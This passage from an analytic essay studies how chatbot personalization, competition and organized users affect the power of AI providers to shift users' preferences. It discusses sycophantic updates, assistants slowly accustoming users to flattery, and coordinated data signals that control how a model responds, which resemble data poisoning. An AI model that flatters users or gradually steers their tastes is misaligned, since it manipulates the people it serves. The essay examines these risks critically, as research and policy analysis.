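With no memory, the shared default removes most of the difference between the two users but also keeps both near 0.5. Full memory preserves the difference, but each answer slightly overshoots the user's latest preference. The preference then shifts toward that answer, and the next answer goes further still. An overshoot of 0.05 eventually moves both users by 0.25.

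In this model, the share of the original gap between users that survives is 0.05/[0.05 + 0.25(1 − *w*)], and the overshoot shifts each user by 0.25 times that share. Relying more on the notes therefore preserves more of the difference between users and increases the drift in the same proportion.

The effect on the population depends on the direction of the overshoot. In this example, both users drift towards warmth. If the assistant instead exaggerated each person's existing leaning, full memory would move the first user to 0.15 and the second to 0.85, widening the gap between them from 0.2 to 0.7. With no overshoot, full memory would leave both users where they started, so personalization would prevent homogenization without steering either of them.

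The size of any real overshoot is unknown. The GPT-4o update and Meta's hearts give some reason to expect one, since both suggest that ratings can reward more agreement or cheerfulness than is good for the answer. A provider could measure the effect of memory by switching it off for randomly chosen users for several months, then comparing how much each group's choices between fixed pairs of answers had changed. Comparing users who have the new memory with those still waiting would be less reliable, because subscribers got it first and may differ from other users.

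### What a designer can choose

Giving more weight to each person's history reduces the risk of pulling unusual users towards the average, but increases the risk that small biases accumulate. In the example, an intermediate weight gave the smallest average movement, but it still removed more than two thirds of the difference between the users. Reducing the overshoot would help at every setting. This requires correcting the shared training, for instance by giving less weight to immediate ratings, so a developer who personalizes still has to deal with the problems of pooled feedback.

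Editable memory gives users some protection against wrong notes, but less against capture, because once a person's taste has changed, a note describing the new taste is correct. A history of changes is more informative, since users can ask whether they would have chosen the way their taste changed.

A designer could also limit how far the assistant may depart from what a user first asked for. A tight limit restrains capture but gets in the way of people who have changed for good reasons, such as a student who has outgrown step-by-step explanations. A loose limit lets the assistant adapt to that student, but also to someone it has slowly accustomed to flattery. Telling the two apart requires a long record of what each person wanted and what the assistant showed them, which privacy protections such as unlinking ratings from user IDs prevent a company from assembling.

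## Do competition, exit and organized users limit the power to steer?

Design limits on drift help only if the provider adopts them. Users can also resist on their own by switching to a rival, doing without an assistant, or coordinating the data they supply. Hardt and colleagues analysed the first two options by considering applicants who, like those in the earlier examples, raise their scores if acceptance is worth the effort.

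### How a good alternative limits power

Suppose acceptance is worth γ to an applicant and the best alternative is worth β. The applicant's surplus is Δγ = γ − β, or zero if the alternative is better. Nobody will spend more than Δγ on changing, which leads to the bound

*P* ≤ 2 × *L* × Δγ.

*L* is the largest change in the measured outcome per unit of cost. (It is not the *L* in the earlier bound on what steering can gain.) Moving from an applicant's starting position to their position under the current rule costs at most Δγ, and so does moving from the start to their position under any new rule. Moving between those two positions therefore costs at most 2Δγ, so the measured outcome changes by at most 2*L*Δγ.

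Suppose a chatbot is worth $20 a month to each user and the next best is worth $17. Adapting to a chatbot's style costs a user $10 for a move across the whole scale from 0 to 1, so *L* is 0.1 per dollar. The $3 difference covers a move of 0.3, so a user who started at 0.5 would accept any position from 0.2 to 0.8. If the current model has already moved them to 0.8, a new one could move them as far as 0.2, a change of 0.6. If the rival improves to $19.50, the bound falls to 0.1. A monopolist faces the same limit, because the alternative can also be a search engine, a friend or doing the task unaided.

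The bound assumes that changing takes people some effort. This is reasonable for someone learning to write prompts that work well with an assistant. It is much less reasonable for tastes, since a person who slowly comes to like warmer answers may have made no effort. If people can change without effort, *L* is infinite and the bound doesn't limit *P*.

Exit is therefore a better defence against steering that people dislike than against steering they like. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, users exposed to covert persuasion were less willing to keep using the assistant. But the people who tried OpenAI's sycophantic update before its release seemed to like it, and a rival may not win many users by flattering them less.

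### Why two identical firms can have no power

Hardt and colleagues also proved that two firms can each have zero performative power if their services are perfect substitutes. Suppose, for example, that applicants' original scores are evenly spread from 0 to 0.8, and each score is the applicant's chance of being qualified. A firm gains one point for each qualified person it accepts and loses one for each unqualified person it accepts. Applicants will put in up to 0.2 of effort.

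A monopolist sets the threshold at 0.7, which only people who started at 0.5 or above will reach. With two firms, either one can attract every applicant by setting a slightly lower threshold than the other. They undercut each other until the threshold is 0.4 and they accept everyone who started at 0.2 or above. On average, half of these people are qualified, so the firms break even.

Neither firm can now change how anyone behaves. If one raises its threshold, all its applicants go to the other firm and behave as before. If it lowers its threshold, the additional people it accepts are mostly unqualified and it loses money, and the theorem considers only actions that don't lose money. The result resembles *Bertrand competition*, where two sellers of identical goods undercut each other until neither makes a profit.

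The theorem requires an identical rival, free and immediate switching, and firms that won't accept losses. A company that subsidises its assistant to win users does not meet the last condition.

People can still change their behavior even when firms have zero power. In the example, a quarter of applicants, those who started between 0.2 and 0.4, raise their scores to get in. Under the monopolist, a quarter also raised their scores, but they were the ones who started between 0.5 and 0.7. Competition doubles the number of people accepted, but the total effort stays the same.

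### Many firms, each with a small share

Hardt and colleagues' third result assumes that each person uses one of *C* firms, chosen at random, and doesn't rely on switching. If one firm changes its model, only 1/*C* of people experience the change, so the firm has at most 1/*C* of a monopolist's power. If all the firms act together, everyone experiences the change and the firms have a monopolist's full power. This could happen through collusion, perhaps because the same investors own shares in all of them. The result holds only if users are split evenly and one firm's changes don't affect another firm's users.

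A firm with less power also gains less from steering. In the earlier warmth example, 60% of users want a warmth of 0.3 and 40% want 0.7. A dry model fits them best, but after three months with a warm model, the first group would want 0.6. The table shows what happens if one of *C* firms switches to the warm model while the others keep the dry one.

| Number of firms | Power of each firm | Loss if it stays dry | Loss if it switches |
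|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

With three or more firms, switching brings no benefit. Hardt and colleagues proved that, as the number of firms grows, a symmetric equilibrium approaches a performatively stable point, where each firm fits the data as they are. Colluding firms would choose the same model as a monopolist that steers.

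These calculations use data from the whole population to measure each firm's loss, although only 1/*C* of the population responds to its model. A chatbot company gets its ratings from its own users, all of whom respond to its model. If they rarely leave, switching to the warm model would lower the company's loss on them from 0.16 to 0.06, however many rivals it had. Dividing a population among many firms therefore limits how far one firm can move the whole population, but may not reduce what the firm gains by steering its own users.

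### How competitive are assistants?

The market for AI assistants in late 2026 isn't split evenly among many firms. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September, and Alphabet reported in October that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. One figure covers a week and the other a month, and people who use both products are counted in both.

ChatGPT's search feature alone has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to the European Commission's *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, a register of very large online platforms and search engines. Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA* gave an earlier figure of 120.4 million. The register lists 119 million for Microsoft's Bing and 364 million for Google Search.

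Using several assistants should weaken each provider's influence. If a person splits their time equally between a warm model and a dry one, and each affects them in proportion to that time, each company can cause only half the change it could if the person used only its model. Hardt and colleagues include people's tendency to stay with one service among the habits that give platforms power. The published totals don't show how many people use more than one assistant.

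How much a user loses by leaving an assistant depends on what it has learned about them. Suppose two assistants are equally good for a newcomer, but each month of saved history makes the user's current assistant worth another $0.50 a month to them. After a year, Δγ is $6. With *L* = 0.1, the bound is 1.2, which is no limit because the scale only runs from 0 to 1. The bound would fall to 0.6 if the user could transfer half the value of their history to the rival, and to zero if they could transfer all of it.

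Gemini's option to import memories from other chatbots should make it easier for people to leave those services, but it won't necessarily reduce the services' influence on their tastes.

### When rivals change in the same direction

None of the ten firms in the table has a reason to switch to the warm model on its own. But if all ten release warmer models at once without any agreement, perhaps because each firm's users rate warm answers higher, the whole population moves by 0.18 on average. That is the same shift a monopolist would cause, although each firm's own power is only 0.018.

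Competition wouldn't reverse the change, because a dry model would now have a loss of 0.34 on people's new tastes, compared with 0.06 for the warm one. Either an all-dry or an all-warm market can sustain itself, so users' eventual tastes depend on what the firms happened to release first.

Switching providers would also do little, since every alternative would have the same effect. This is a realistic concern because researchers have found similar answers across companies, although they disagree about how similar the answers are. A regulator who measured each company separately would find ten small values of *P*. To measure the joint effect, the regulator would have to treat the ten companies as a single provider whose action set includes a warmer release by all of them.

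### Does competition reward variety?

In some markets, competition may make people's work more varied. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) models people who use AI tools to make things for the same customers. Each tool has a ranking of possible outputs that users can't change, but they can make the tool choose more randomly. If several people produce the same thing, each earns less from it.

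In Raghavan's simplest example, two people each choose between a product worth 3 and a product worth 2, and split the value if they choose the same one. If both always made the first product, each would earn 1.5 and could do better by sometimes making the second. At equilibrium each makes the first product with probability *p*, where both choices pay equally:

3 × (1 − *p*/2) = 2 × (1 − (1 − *p*)/2).

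This gives *p* = 0.8. Customers would be best served at *p* = 0.6, because the two people would then be less likely to leave one product unmade. The average value of the products available is 3 if nobody varies their choice, 3.6 at equilibrium and 3.8 at the optimum.

Raghavan proved that variety increases with the number of competitors and with the penalty for producing the same thing, but never exceeds the level that maximizes total value. The total value at equilibrium is at least half the maximum achievable.

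A tool that performs well in isolation can also lose to a more varied one. Raghavan tested six small language models on Scattergories, a game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter. Playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time, compared with 68% for Phi 3.5. When more players competed and split the points for identical answers, Phi 3.5 did better because its valid answers were more varied. A developer can therefore gain users by serving a niche that other tools neglect.

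Raghavan therefore argues that homogenization is unlikely to last in competitive markets. The argument applies to advertising slogans or novels, where similarity costs the producer money, but not to requests for medical advice or help with an angry email, because the person asking loses nothing when a stranger gets the same answer. Raghavan's model also assumes that everyone wants the same thing from the tool, so it doesn't address whether different people's tastes converge.

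The result also holds only if the tools differ. In Raghavan's tests, switching models changed the answers much more than rewording the prompt did. If larger models from different companies favour the same answers, switching will add less variety.

### Organized users

Users can also try to influence a model without leaving it. In *algorithmic collective action*, a group coordinates changes to the data its members supply. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, consider a developer who gets a fraction α of its data from such a group and the rest from everyone else. The group adds a recognisable feature, called a signal, to its examples and pairs it with the outcome it wants. It succeeds whenever the trained model responds to the signal with that outcome. The success rate is at least

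1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ,

where ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal. For a group that makes up 1% of users, the guarantee is about 90% if one ordinary example in 1,000 contains the signal, but only 1% if one in 100 does.

This is because a model learns what a signal means from the examples that contain it. In the first case, a million examples include 10,000 from the group and only about 990 others with the signal, so the group's examples outnumber the others by about ten to one. A small group can therefore control how a model responds to something rare, even though it can barely shift the pooled average behind everyone's default answers.

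Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect the group's reward to performativity: the more a platform's predictions influence sales, the more sellers can gain by organizing to change those predictions. Suppose a platform's decision to promote a product adds $100 to its sales, and the group gets the platform to promote its members' products 90% of the time. If the signal itself doesn't affect sales, members gain $90 each on average.

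The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' project page, *Soziale Grundlagen der Informatik*, reports that experiments with language models on freelancers' résumés supported the theory. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulation in which users each added the same song to a playlist. A large recommendation model trained on the playlists then recommended the song more often, while other users' recommendations barely changed. A single altered playlist had little effect.

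Much of the later work studies groups that are less well coordinated. The original theory assumed that every member follows the plan, while *Sync or Sink* (2025) gives guarantees for groups whose members make mistakes. Several groups may also act on the same model at once. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed how the result depends on the groups' sizes and how compatible their goals are. Their follow-up, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), provides bounds that each group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others. They tested these bounds on classifiers trained on synthetic and US Census data, so the results don't establish how well such groups would do against a chatbot company.

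A chatbot company could also make collective action harder by filtering out coordinated ratings or by training with *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the model. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) examines collective action under this kind of training. The limit would probably matter most for rare patterns supplied by a few people, which small groups rely on. Companies have good reasons for such defences, since people who want to corrupt a model can use the same methods as organized users.

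Recruiting members is also difficult because everyone who would like the changed model gets it whether or not they took part, so people are tempted to leave the work to others. Withholding data, sometimes called a *data strike*, can backfire. In the earlier 70:30 example, if half of those who prefer careful answers stopped rating, the share of choices in favor of blunt answers would rise from 52.6% to 61%. A strike can reduce the value of a company's data, but a minority that wants different answers would do better to rate more often.

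### What EU law requires

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. The category is for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, including assessing and reducing systemic risks from its service and algorithms. These include risks to elections, fundamental rights, public security, minors, and users' physical and mental well-being.

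This comes close to requiring an assessment of population-level influence, but the announcement doesn't mention gradual changes in preferences or a loss of diversity. OpenAI would probably have to consider these only where they affected one of the protected interests, such as if ChatGPT's answers shifted many voters' opinions before an election. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the DSA also names media pluralism. They expect the assessment to cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility.

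It is unclear how far the obligations extend to conversations that don't involve a web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision doesn't appear to separate the chat function from search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that chat could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. But they note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging service. If regulators read the rules narrowly, much of the pooled feedback from ordinary conversations could fall outside the assessment.

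The designation also gives approved researchers the right to request data for studies of systemic risks and of OpenAI's efforts to reduce them. They might ask for results from A/B tests that OpenAI has run. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation, is using the same right to study whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by diverting readers from news sites. But access to data alone wouldn't let outside researchers run the trial with separately retrained cohorts.

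The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which it defines to include negative effects on society as a whole. That definition is broad enough to cover large-scale influence on preferences, but it doesn't mention such influence or include a way to measure it.

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission's register showed no enforcement action against ChatGPT beyond its designation. The register did not list the Gemini app or Claude as separate services. The Commission had opened an investigation into Grok, but as part of its supervision of X, the social network Grok is built into.
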